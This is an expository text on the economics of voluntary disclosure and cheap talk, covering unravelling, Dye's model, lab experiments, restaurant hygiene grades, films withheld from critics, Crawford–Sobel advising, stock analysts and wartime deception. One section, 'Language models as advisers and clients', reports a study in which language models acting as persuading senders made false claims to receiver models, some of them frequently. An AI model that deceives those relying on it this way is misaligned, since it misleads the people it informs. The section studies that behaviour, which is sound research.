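Suppose quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the seller knows it and can prove it for free. Buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. If all sellers stayed silent, buyers would pay 3. A seller of quality 5 could get 5 by proving it and a seller of quality 4 could get 4, so both would speak. The remaining silent sellers would average 2, so a seller of quality 3 would speak too. The average would then fall to 1.5, so a seller of quality 2 would also speak. Only a seller of quality 1 would be left, and he gets 1 whether he speaks or not.

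Economists call this unravelling, and it does not depend on the particular numbers. In any silent group with more than one level of quality, the best member's quality is above the average, so that seller gains by speaking. In equilibrium, only sellers of the lowest quality can stay silent. Every other seller's reporting rule gives silence a probability of zero, so silence identifies the worst quality as surely as proof would. A buyer who conditions naively treats silence as uninformative and still expects a quality of 3.

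The result requires proof to be free. Suppose instead that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and proof costs c. If sellers below some level x stay silent, buyers pay a silent seller x/2, while a seller at x nets x − c by proving his quality. He is indifferent when x = 2c, so a cost of 0.1 keeps the bottom fifth of sellers silent. The result also requires buyers to know that the seller has the information, since otherwise he might be silent out of ignorance. Buyers must also infer low quality from silence, and sellers must expect them to.

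### When the seller may have nothing to show

In 1985 the accounting theorist Ronald Dye analysed what happens when buyers are unsure whether the seller knows the quality of what he is selling. Suppose quality is uniform on 0 to 1, proving it costs nothing, and there is an even chance that the seller is uninformed. An uninformed seller has nothing to show and cannot prove his ignorance, so he stays silent. An informed seller speaks if his quality is above x, the price buyers pay a silent seller.

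Uninformed sellers make up ½ of all sellers and have an average quality of ½. Informed sellers with quality below x make up x/2 of all sellers and have an average quality of x/2. Buyers cannot tell these groups apart, so they pay the average over both:

x = [½ × ½ + (x/2) × (x/2)] ÷ [½ + x/2].

This simplifies to x² + 2x − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Informed sellers below 0.414 stay silent and those above it speak. Unravelling stops there because the uninformed sellers raise the average quality of the silent group. The best of the informed sellers who stay silent already gets a price equal to his quality, so he gains nothing by speaking.

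If the chance that the seller is uninformed is u, the same steps give x = √u ÷ (1 + √u), and the share of silent sellers who are uninformed is √u.

| Chance that a seller is uninformed | Informed sellers stay silent below | Share of silent sellers who are uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.091 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.240 | 32% |
| 50% | 0.414 | 71% |
| 90% | 0.487 | 95% |

Even slight doubt about whether a seller is informed lets many informed sellers hide what they know. If only one seller in a hundred is uninformed, 9 per cent of the informed ones can pass for uninformed by staying silent, and nine in ten silent sellers are hiding something.

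Buyers in Dye's model are right on average. When a seller is equally likely to be informed or uninformed, they pay 0.414 for a silent seller's product, which is the average quality of such products. Uninformed sellers lose because their products are worth 0.5 on average, and informed sellers who stay silent gain because theirs are worth 0.207 on average.

### Forty-five rounds of silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested whether people draw the inference when the seller certainly knows the quality and can prove it for free. Their main sessions, at a Harvard Business School laboratory, had 324 participants. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired participants anonymously and drew a number from 1 to 5 for each pair, with each number equally likely. The sender saw the number and could either report it truthfully or skip. The instructions told the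 receiver that a blank screen meant the sender had chosen to skip. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of a half.

As in the urn experiment, the receiver earned more for guessing accurately, and the sender earned more when the receiver guessed high. A sender gained about 17 points if the receiver guessed 2 and lost about 29 if the receiver guessed 1. If receivers had treated silence as proof of a 1, a sender who withheld a 2 would have ended up about 46 points worse off than one who revealed it.

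Senders reported about 95 per cent of the 4s and 5s and more than 80 per cent of the 3s, but only 44.5 per cent of the 2s and 11 per cent of the 1s. Withholding a 2 was more profitable than reporting it. In the sessions without feedback, receivers guessed about 2.3 on average after silence, but the hidden numbers averaged about 1.8. Two in five receivers ignoring the silence and guessing 3, while the others guessed the correct average, would produce that gap.

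The sessions differed in whether participants kept the same role throughout and whether they learned the number, the sender's choice and the guess after each round.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 2s reported | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Guess after silence, rounds 1–15 | 2.33 | 2.46 | 2.19 |
| Hidden number, rounds 1–15 | 1.81 | 1.88 | 1.90 |
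| Guess after silence, rounds 31–45 | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| Hidden number, rounds 31–45 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |

Only the sessions with feedback closed the gap. Receivers who learned they had guessed too high tended to guess lower the next time a sender stayed silent. Jin and colleagues describe this as convergence to the unravelling equilibrium, though it was not quite complete. In the last five rounds with feedback, senders reported every 3 but still withheld a third of the 2s.

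After the 45 rounds, participants stated their beliefs about the other side. Senders with fixed roles expected receivers to guess 2.27 on average after silence, and the actual average was 2.24. Receivers in the same sessions thought that senders had reported 27 per cent of the 2s, but senders had reported 42 per cent. Receivers knew that senders rarely reported a 1, but they underestimated how often senders reported a 2 or a 3. They therefore overestimated the chance that a hidden number was a 2 or a 3, and their guesses followed these beliefs closely.

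Many participants who switched roles withheld numbers shrewdly as senders but, as receivers, guessed too high when senders stayed silent. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's task is harder. A sender holding a 2 only has to estimate what the receiver will guess if no number is shown. The receiver has to imagine what senders would do with each of the five numbers, then infer from silence which ones they might be hiding. Hiding low numbers as senders did not teach people to do this, since receivers who switched roles did no better than those who kept the same one.

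In one extra task, participants played for ten times the money against a computer that repeated choices from earlier rounds. Senders came closer to the best available payoff, but receivers still did not improve significantly. Kindness towards the sender probably does not explain the receivers' high guesses, because the computer had nothing to gain from them.

The study's 2018 revision does not support publishing statistics about silence as a remedy, though this seems easier than giving feedback on every transaction. In a VoxEU column on the first version, the three researchers had reported that telling receivers how often senders had disclosed each number improved their guesses and raised disclosure. In the revision, participants saw the totals for all 45 rounds and then played five more, and neither guesses nor disclosure changed significantly. In the sessions without feedback, the average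 guess after silence went from 2.13 to 2.17.

### Hygiene cards in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, Los Angeles County began issuing a letter grade after each hygiene inspection, on a standard card for the restaurant's window. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its inspection score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5 per cent more revenue than a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent and cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 per cent, which suggests that kitchens really became cleaner.

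Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card, while others let restaurants choose for several months. The card's effect on hygiene was nearly the same under either rule. We would expect this if unravelling works, because restaurants with decent grades will post them anyway and customers will assume the worst of the rest. But most cities without a mandate adopted one within the year, and Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants may have been preparing for it.

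Maricopa County introduced a voluntary restaurant grading scheme in 2011, and the results look much less like unravelling. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58 per cent of inspections led to a grade posted online. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less, as one would expect, but among those with an A, the cleaner ones disclosed less often.

Neither doubt about whether a restaurant has a grade nor careless diners would explain why the cleanest restaurants withheld their grades. Bederson and colleagues think some of them were countersignalling, or omitting a good signal because only weaker competitors need it. A restaurant with a strong reputation might choose not to post its grade card to set itself apart from those with nothing else to show. *False Modesty* likewise examines whether people sometimes take a boast as bad news. If they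 do, the best silent seller may not gain by speaking, and unravelling never starts.

### Films that critics did not see

Film studios usually show their films to critics before they open, but they withhold some. A studio has seen its own film, so audiences have little reason to doubt that it knows how good the film is. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films and found that those withheld from critics earned 10 to 30 per cent more in the United States than their quality and other features would predict.

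The researchers' companion paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013), covers 1,414 films released from 2000 to 2009. Studios withheld 163 of them from critics before release. Critics later gave the withheld films an average score of about 30 out of 100, and none scored 67 or more. If unravelling were complete, studios would withhold only the very worst films and would earn no extra revenue by doing so.

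Brown and colleagues explain the extra revenue with a model in which moviegoers take different numbers of steps in the unravelling argument. A moviegoer who takes no steps expects an unreviewed film to be average, at 50 on a percentile scale. One who takes one step assumes that studios withhold every film below 50 from critics, and so expects 25. Further steps bring the estimate closer to zero, but if few people take them, a studio with a poor film gains by withholding it.

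Moviegoers' later ratings fit this account. They rated withheld films about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than films of similar quality that critics had reviewed in advance. The extra revenue was also smaller abroad, especially in Mexico, where films usually opened later and American reviews were already available.

These comparisons do not prove that withholding a film raises its revenue, because studios choose which films to withhold. Perhaps they withhold bad films with unusually good trailers. Brown and colleagues argue that studios would then advertise those films heavily, but the revenue advantage was smaller for withheld films with larger advertising budgets. The advantage was clear in 2006–2009, when studios withheld about 18 per cent of films, but not in 2000–2005, when they withheld about 6 per cent. Studios may have needed several years to discover how little audiences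 inferred from missing reviews, or the earlier period may have had too few withheld films to show an advantage.

### Hiding one flaw out of two

Most products have more than one attribute. If a company reports its sales in New York but not in Boston, investors can see that it disclosed one figure and withheld the other. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) tested whether seeing this contrast makes people more suspicious. In the experiment, 120 students at the University of Maryland played 50 rounds with fixed roles and no feedback. Half played a game much like that of Jin and colleagues. In the other half, each sender had two independent numbers and could show both, one or neither, and the receiver guessed both.

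Senders disclosed more bad news when they had two numbers instead of one. They revealed 33.4 per cent of their 1s and 2s, compared with 16.5 per cent, while disclosure of higher numbers hardly changed. In 37 per cent of rounds they showed one number and hid the other, usually the lower one. In theory they should do this only when the hidden number is a 1, but in about half of these cases it was higher.

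Receivers were no more suspicious in the game with two numbers than in the game with one. Their average guess for a hidden number was 2.58 with two numbers and 2.25 with one, although the hidden numbers averaged less than 2 in both games. Even when a sender had shown a 4 and hidden the other number, receivers thought the hidden one might be a 5.

The senders' beliefs explain why they disclosed more. Senders expected receivers to guess 1.97 on average if senders showed neither number, but only 1.75 for the hidden number if they showed the other. They expected an inference that receivers did not make, so they revealed more low numbers than was profitable. Buyers can therefore benefit when sellers think they are more suspicious than they are, at least until sellers learn otherwise.

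### Doubt or failure to reason

Buyers may be generous towards a silent seller because they reasonably doubt that he has anything to disclose, as in Dye's model, or because they have not thought through why he is silent. The price they pay cannot show which reason applies. On the scale from 1 to 5, a perfectly rational buyer who thought that 28 per cent of sellers were uninformed would expect 2.24 from a silent one. The average guess was also 2.24 in the fixed-role sessions of Jin and colleagues, where every sender was informed.

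The explanations can be separated by comparing the quality buyers expect from silent sellers with the quality they get. If buyers hold a well-founded doubt, the two should match on average. If buyers fail to reason about silence, they will be disappointed. Receivers in the laboratory guessed too high even though the instructions had removed any doubt, so a failure to reason can keep sellers silent even without Dye's mechanism. The low ratings for films withheld from critics are weaker evidence of the same failure, because reviews also help people find films that suit their taste. Without reviews, an audience might be unhappy even if it had judged the film's overall quality correctly. But poor matching to taste would not explain why such films earned more.

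Doubt about whether the sender has information also matters when the sender may have none. Farina and Leccese report that experiments by King and Wallin (1991) and Dickhaut and colleagues (2003), in which the sender might be uninformed, broadly agreed with Dye's theory. Sellers also make mistakes. When Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) replaced the receiver with a computer, which cannot be naive about silence, some senders still withheld information they should have disclosed.

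Another way to test whether buyers neglect silence is to let them learn the true quality after each purchase. If they have been neglecting it, they have reason to lower their average estimate of silent sellers, which they would not have if the silence came from a known share of sellers who really are uninformed. In the laboratory, buyers lowered their estimates. Jin and colleagues therefore expect voluntary disclosure to work better for qualities that buyers soon discover and often meet again, such as whether a cereal is crunchy, than for the fat in a salad dressing or the cleanliness of a kitchen. They are also sceptical about houses and cars, which people buy too rarely to learn much from their mistakes.

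The right remedy depends on why buyers do not treat silence as bad news. If they fail to reason about silence, a rule requiring sellers to disclose can make that reasoning unnecessary. If they doubt that the seller knows, such a rule may achieve little, because he can claim to have nothing to disclose or can avoid finding out. Matthews and Postlewaite studied such avoidance in a 1985 model of sellers who decide whether to test their own products. Compulsory testing prevents sellers from claiming ignorance, even if disclosure stays voluntary. Restaurant inspections do this for diners who know that inspectors visit every kitchen, but diners who have never heard of the grades will not notice that one is missing.

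## An adviser whose words cost nothing

The sellers in the last section could withhold the truth but not lie. An adviser's opinion is cheap talk, so he can say anything. His client should believe him if he wants the same thing she does and ignore him if he wants the opposite. Most advisers fall in between. A fund manager, for example, may want his client to choose good investments but also to invest a little more than suits her.

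Crawford and Sobel (1982) found in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such an adviser can tell his client roughly, but never exactly, what he knows, and that his reports get less precise as his aims move away from hers.

### Exact figures and rough ones

Suppose the state t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the adviser knows it. The receiver chooses an action a and loses (a − t)², so she wants a to equal t. The adviser loses (a − t − b)², so he wants a to equal t + b. Both of them know b, the adviser's bias.

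Let b be 1/20. If the receiver takes the adviser's figures at face value, the adviser will say 0.45 when the state is 0.40. If she learns to subtract 0.05, he will say 0.50. No discount solves the problem, because he can add whatever she subtracts. More generally, if every message revealed the state exactly, an adviser who knew that the state was 0.40 would send the message meant for 0.45.

Suppose the adviser can say only "low", "middle" or "high", and the receiver responds with actions of 1/15, 3/10 and 11/15. If the state is 0.45, the adviser would like an action of 0.50. "Middle" gets him 0.30, which is 0.20 too low, and "high" gets him 0.73, which is 0.23 too high. He would exaggerate slightly if he could, but "high" takes the action further from 0.50 than "middle" does, so he says "middle", which is also what the receiver wants him to say.

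The boundaries between messages have to be in the right places for this to work. Call them t₁, t₂ and so on, with t₀ = 0 and the last one equal to 1. When the receiver hears that the state is between two boundaries, her best action is the midpoint. An adviser whose state is exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the messages on either side, so the action he wants must be halfway between the two midpoints:

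tᵢ + b = ½ × [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2].

Rearranging gives

(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 1/5 when the bias is 1/20. If there are three intervals and the lowest has length w, then w + (w + 1/5) + (w + 2/5) = 1, so w is 2/15 and the cut points are 2/15 and 7/15. A fourth interval would not fit, because even if the lowest had no length, the other three would have a total length of 1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5, which is more than 1. In general, N messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

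The next table shows the most informative equilibrium for several biases. As before, informativeness is the correlation between the state and the receiver's action.

| Bias | Most messages possible | Cut points | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 1/8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1/5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | none | 0 |

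An adviser who wants a high action is more precise about bad news than about good news. With a bias of 1/5, his "low" means that the state is in the bottom tenth, and his "high" means that it is anywhere above that.

Whatever the adviser's bias, even zero, there is an equilibrium in which he conveys nothing. If the receiver ignores him, he has no reason to choose his words carefully, and if he chooses them at random, she is right to ignore him. With a bias of 1/20, there are equilibria with one, two and three messages. Before the adviser learns the state, both parties prefer the three-message equilibrium, but the model does not guarantee that they will reach it.

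Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria with such intervals exist under more general assumptions than a uniform distribution and squared losses. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the proof and corrected it, but the theorem still holds.

### Who pays for the bias

The adviser's bias does not raise the receiver's average action. She allows for his reporting rule, so her average action equals the average state, ½, in every equilibrium. With a bias of 1/20 and three messages, her expected loss is 0.0159 and his is 0.0184. If he could report exactly and be believed, her loss would be zero and his would be 0.0025. He would prefer to give up the freedom to exaggerate, but he cannot commit to doing so. A later section, on drug trials, covers sources who can commit.

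The receiver could also let the adviser choose the action. He would choose t + b, and she would lose b², or 0.0025, less than a sixth of what she loses by listening to him and then deciding. Letting him choose is better than ignoring him until the bias reaches about 0.29, by which point he can no longer tell her anything. This assumes she knows his bias. If it might be much larger than she thinks, letting him choose is riskier than listening to him.

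### Students who said too much

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested the theory on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer drew a number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender, who told the receiver a number. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most if the action matched the true number, and the sender earned most if it exceeded the true number by d. The researchers set d to 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. No two students played together more than once, and both players learned the true number after each round.

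In theory, senders tell the truth when d is 0.5. When d is 1.2, they reveal only whether the number is at most 3, and when d is 2, only whether it is 1. When d is 4, they reveal nothing. The table compares these predictions with results from three sessions with 92 participants in all.

| Bias (d) | State and message: theory | State and message: actual | Message and action: theory | Message and action: actual | State and action: theory | State and action: actual |
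|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.21 |

All the correlations fell as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. But at every bias except the smallest, senders' messages were more informative than the theory allows, and receivers relied on them more. Cai and Wang call this overcommunication. It did not always improve decisions. At biases of 1.2 and 2, receivers' actions followed the state slightly less closely than in equilibrium, though only the difference at 2 was statistically significant.

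With a bias of 4, senders said "9" in 332 of 580 rounds, but they did not say it at random.

| Message | Times sent | Average true number | Receivers' average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Receivers discounted the higher messages heavily, but not quite enough. In one 31-round session that Cai and Wang ran with the bias fixed at 4, receivers earned about 66 points a round. They would have earned 72 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. The messages did contain useful information, since receivers would have earned 77 by responding as well as possible to what senders actually did.

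The students did not improve with practice, as neither payoffs nor correlations showed a clear trend over the 31 rounds. Cai and Wang contrast this with an experiment by Blume and colleagues (2001), in which participants played 60 rounds and saw a summary of everyone's past play. In that experiment, senders grew more guarded and receivers less gullible. Overcommunication persisted when the sender's own information was sometimes wrong, so deference to experts does not seem to be the cause. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among participants in Taiwan.

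### Scruples or shallow reasoning

One explanation for overcommunication is that people dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Navin Kartik, divides most earlier theory into models where a source cannot lie and models where lying itself carries no penalty. An aversion to lying falls between these extremes, and even a weak aversion can make a large difference.

Suppose an adviser who says m when the state is t suffers an extra loss of k(m − t)². If the scale has no upper limit, there is an equilibrium in which he overstates the state by b/k and the receiver subtracts b/k. Exaggerating slightly more would raise her action, but at the margin the extra loss from misstating the state cancels his gain. She therefore learns the state exactly, though every figure he gives is false. If the scale ends at 1 or 9, advisers with good news run out of room to exaggerate, and their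 reports bunch at the top.

The other explanation is limited strategic thinking, or level-k reasoning, which the next section covers. In this account, the simplest senders tell the truth and the simplest receivers believe them. Senders one step up add their bias to the true number, and receivers one step up subtract it. Senders two steps up always say "9", and receivers two steps up always choose 5. A population that mixes these types will overcommunicate even if nobody minds lying.

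Cai and Wang sorted the 32 participants in their long session by these patterns, assigning people to a type if at least 60 per cent of their choices fitted it. As senders, only two usually told the truth, while eight usually added the bias and ten usually said "9" whatever the true number was. Another four responded almost optimally to how receivers actually behaved, and eight fitted no type. The truthful strategy earned about 23 points a round, when the best available earned 50. As receivers, the two truthful senders also tended to believe what others told them. Failing to think about the other side's incentives would explain both habits, whereas scruples about lying would not explain their credulity. Two people are too few to settle the matter, and a model in which players make random mistakes also fitted the data fairly well.

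Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, recorded where senders looked on the screen and how far their pupils dilated. Senders examined the payoffs as level-k reasoning predicts. By combining messages with eye movements, the researchers could guess the true state about twice as often as equilibrium predicts. Receivers with access to the same data could have earned 16 to 21 per cent more.

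Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, ran an experiment to separate the two explanations. Their 240 participants at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology played two games in which a sender had a reason to mislead a receiver. They then reported the lower of two dice rolls, earning more for a higher report, with no receiver to mislead. In the main sessions, 160 of them played the sender-receiver games in teams of two. Before choosing, teammates told each other what they expected their opponents to do and why. The computer then carried out one teammate's choice at random, so both had a reason to argue for what they really thought best.

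Lafky and colleagues found that people's honesty about dice did little to predict their honesty with receivers in the other games, though it should have if people tell the truth because they dislike lying. Telling participants whether the current round would count towards their opponents' pay made no difference, so concern for the other side does not seem to explain much. The great majority of truthful messages were the most profitable choice given what the sender expected receivers to do.

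That last result depends partly on the game. The sender in the first game knew whether a colour was blue or green. If it was blue, he and the receiver both did best when she believed him, so a sender who expected to be believed would tell the truth out of self-interest. In Cai and Wang's game with a bias of 4, a sender who expects to be believed should nearly always exaggerate. The first experiment shows that truthful messages need not come from scruples, but it doesn't explain why some people stay truthful when it costs them money.

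Other evidence points to scruples. Lafky and colleagues cite Gneezy (2005), who found that people sometimes turned down a gain if getting it required a lie, though they accepted the same division of money when no lie was needed. Some senders in the urn experiment described earlier also avoided misleading the receiver. But Wood (2016) estimated both the share of honest participants and their depth of reasoning from one experiment, and also found that limited reasoning mattered more. On present evidence, limited reasoning explains most overcommunication, and scruples explain some of the rest.

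### Stock analysts and their readers

Stock analysts publish recommendations such as "strong buy", "buy" and "hold". Some work for banks that also underwrite share issues, which means selling a company's new shares to investors for a fee. An analyst at such a bank has a reason to speak well of its clients. Analysts' recommendations tend to be favourable, and more so when their employer has underwritten the company's shares.

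In *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?* (2007), Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar examined how investors allow for this. They used New York Stock Exchange trading records and treated the size of a trade as a sign of what kind of investor made it. They then estimated whether each kind bought or sold unusually heavily after a recommendation.

| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
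|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought |
| Buy | No reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No reaction |

Large traders treated each recommendation as one step worse than its literal meaning, and discounted it further when the analyst's employer had underwritten the company's shares. Small traders took the recommendations literally, much like the laboratory receivers who believed what they heard.

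These estimates do not show why small traders took the words literally. Someone investing a small sum may reasonably not spend time finding out which bank underwrote a company's shares. But that would not explain why small traders took an ordinary "buy" at face value, since analysts without underwriting ties also skewed their recommendations upwards, and traders could have discounted all recommendations without researching any bank. Trade size is also an imperfect guide to who is trading, because a large investor can split an order into small pieces. This would make the two groups look more alike, so the true difference may be greater than measured.

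### What a second adviser adds

A receiver who doubts her adviser may ask another. Suppose two advisers know the state exactly, want an action 1/20 higher than is best for her, and report at the same time. The receiver can announce that she will act on the lower figure. If one adviser tells the truth, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, since she will ignore the higher figure, and he loses by understating. Truth-telling is therefore an equilibrium, even though the advisers share a bias.

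This fails if the advisers can make small errors. Each adviser's figure then matters only when it is the lower of the two, which is when he would most like to raise it, so both will inflate their figures.

Advisers with opposite biases seem more promising, because each has a reason to expose the other, but it is harder to say what the receiver should do when they disagree. Suppose one adviser wants an action 0.05 too high and the other wants one 0.05 too low. The first says the state is 0.52 and the second says 0.50. Either the state is 0.50 and the first adviser is exaggerating, or it is 0.52 and the second is understating. To deter the first lie, the receiver's action must not fall between 0.50 and 0.60, since the first adviser would prefer anything in that range to 0.50. To deter the second, it must not fall between 0.42 and 0.52. So she has to choose 0.42 or less, or 0.60 or more. The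 threat of such an action keeps the advisers honest, but it is hard to see why she would carry it out when both have put the state at about 0.51.

Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that a decision maker can avoid this problem when the question has several dimensions. Suppose a town council must set spending on roads and schools. Two advisers know the right amounts. Adviser A wants 4 million more for each than the council would choose, and adviser B wants 4 million more for roads only. The council takes the roads figure from A and the total from B, then gives schools the rest.

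B has fixed the total, so if A overstates the roads figure, the extra money comes from schools. A wants more for both by the same amount, so he has no reason to shift money between them. If B overstates the total, the extra money goes to schools, where B agrees with the council. Both advisers therefore tell the truth, and the council learns both amounts exactly, however large the biases are. The method works whenever the advisers' biases point along different lines, because the council can then let each adviser influence the decision only in a direction where he and the council agree.

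Battaglini's equilibrium is fragile. The council has to know the direction of each bias, and the advisers must not collude, even though both would gain if A added 4 million to the roads figure and B added 4 million to the total. The two reports can also be incompatible. If A says that roads need 12 million and B says that the total is 10 million, schools would have to get less than nothing. The council must then decide whom to disbelieve, and if it decides badly, an adviser may gain by lying.

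*Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, by Lai, Lim and Wang, tested this logic with two senders and two dimensions, each with two possible values. Participants followed the equilibrium when each sender's ideal action agreed with the receiver's on one dimension. They followed it less closely when the researchers removed that agreement in some states. Limiting what the senders could say, so that impossible combinations of messages never arose, largely restored the predicted behaviour. Limiting the messages didn't help when such combinations could still arise and the equilibrium required implausible beliefs about them.

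Competition helped even less in an experiment on a one-dimensional question. Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders report at the same time to a receiver who did not know their biases. Senders consistently exaggerated, and did so more as the experiment went on, until communication broke down. Neither limited reasoning nor gradual learning fully explained the pattern. A second opinion is most useful to a receiver who knows how each adviser is biased.

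### Language models as advisers and clients

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) uses language models as both sender and receiver. The sender saw the true values of 12 or 24 attributes of a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, each scored from 0 to 4. It chose which attributes to make claims about and added a short persuasive statement. The receiver could check some of the claims, at a cost, before estimating every attribute, but half the attributes could not be checked.

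The sender gained from accurate estimates of some attributes and high estimates of others. Each claim it made reduced its payoff, and it lost its whole reward for persuasion if a conclusive check contradicted one. Both models knew these rules. Five models played 90 games in every pairing of sender and receiver. The table gives average results for the version with 12 attributes.

| Model | Payoff as sender | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of checks | Payoff as receiver |
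|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers. Kimi and Gemini fit this description, but GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both roles, and across all five models, payoffs in the two roles are, if anything, slightly positively correlated. The receivers were about equally accurate, and their payoffs differed mainly because some spent much more on checks, so the ranking is weak evidence of which models are gullible. When the researchers gave Grok advice on checking drawn from the best play in the tournament, its average payoff as a receiver rose by 6.5 per cent in the larger games and 0.8 per cent in the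 smaller ones, mostly because it spent less.

Lying gave senders only a modest advantage. Kimi often made false claims, including about attributes the receiver could check, and earned 0.53 in the smaller games. GPT-4.1-mini made no false claims by the study's measures and earned 0.47. In the larger games, receivers caught Kimi's false claims more often, and Grok overtook it as the best sender.

To test the effect of checking, the researchers reran the games under two other rules, using only Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver. Under cheap talk, claims were free and the receiver could check nothing. Grok made far more false claims, and GPT-5-mini became more suspicious. Under full disclosure, the receiver saw the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned. Grok then made few false claims but left out unfavourable attributes, as the sellers in the last section did. The receiver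 was most accurate under full disclosure, less accurate under the mixed rules, and least accurate under cheap talk.

A comparison based on one pair of models may not hold for others. The instructions also told senders to persuade and explained exactly how they would be scored, so the results do not show how often a model would mislead someone without such a prompt. Mahmud and colleagues did not calculate an equilibrium, because the models could write anything and there were too many possible messages. Without an equilibrium for comparison, we cannot tell whether the models told each other more than theory predicts, as the students in Los Angeles did.

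## An army that wants its attack expected elsewhere

The advisers in the last section shared some of their clients' aims. Opposing armies share almost no aims, so a commander should give no weight to what the enemy tells him about its plans. Yet armies go to great trouble to mislead each other, and sometimes appear to succeed.

### What the Allies sent and what the Germans believed

In the first half of 1944 the Allies prepared to land in Normandy while trying to make Germany expect the main landing in the Pas-de-Calais, the part of the French coast nearest England. This deception, the southern half of Operation Fortitude, centred on an imaginary army group in south-east England, nominally under a real general, George Patton. Radio operators sent the traffic such a force would have produced, and crews moored dummy landing craft where German aircraft might see them. Double agents, whom Germany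 took for its own spies, reported on the imaginary troops.

The best known of these agents was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who worked for British intelligence under the code name Garbo. He and his case officer invented a network of more than twenty informants, which the German secret service believed was real. Three days after the Normandy landing, he told the Germans that it was a diversion meant to draw away their reserves before a larger attack elsewhere.

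It is harder to establish what German commanders believed. Gerd von Rundstedt, who commanded in the west, had long expected a landing near Calais because the crossing was short, although Hitler had at times thought Normandy likely. German intelligence believed the imaginary army group was real. On 10 June the high command cancelled an order to send an SS armoured division from Belgium to Normandy, and many of the troops near Calais stayed there for weeks.

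Roger Hesketh, who helped to run the deception and later wrote its history, gave Garbo's message much of the credit for the cancelled order. But an intelligence officer at Hitler's headquarters had noted on the report that it confirmed a view they already held. Other reports also supported that view, and later historians, including Mary Kathryn Barbier, have been more cautious about how much Fortitude achieved. The Germans certainly held a false belief, but it is uncertain how much of it was due to the Allies.

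### Why talk should change nothing

*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts with the choice between Calais and Normandy. The attacker chooses where to land and the defender chooses which place to guard, without seeing each other's choice. The next table gives the attacker's payoffs from *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*. The defender's payoffs are the same numbers with the opposite sign.

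| | Defender guards Calais | Defender guards Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker lands at Calais | −1 | 2 |
| Attacker lands in Normandy | 1 | −1 |

Both sides know that an undefended Calais is the bigger prize. Let q be the chance that the defender guards Calais. The attacker then expects 2 − 3q from Calais and 2q − 1 from Normandy. If one payoff were larger, he would always land there, and the defender would always be waiting for him. The two are equal when q is 0.6. The defender is indifferent when the attacker lands in Normandy 60 per cent of the time. In equilibrium, both sides use these probabilities, and the attacker's average payoff is 0.2.

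Suppose the attacker announces a destination before either side moves. If an announcement raised the probability of a landing in Normandy above 60 per cent, the defender would guard Normandy, and the attacker would regret having given himself away. The attacker can always secure 0.2 by randomising as before, and the defender can hold him to 0.2 by ignoring what he says. Cheap talk between these enemies therefore conveys no information in equilibrium.

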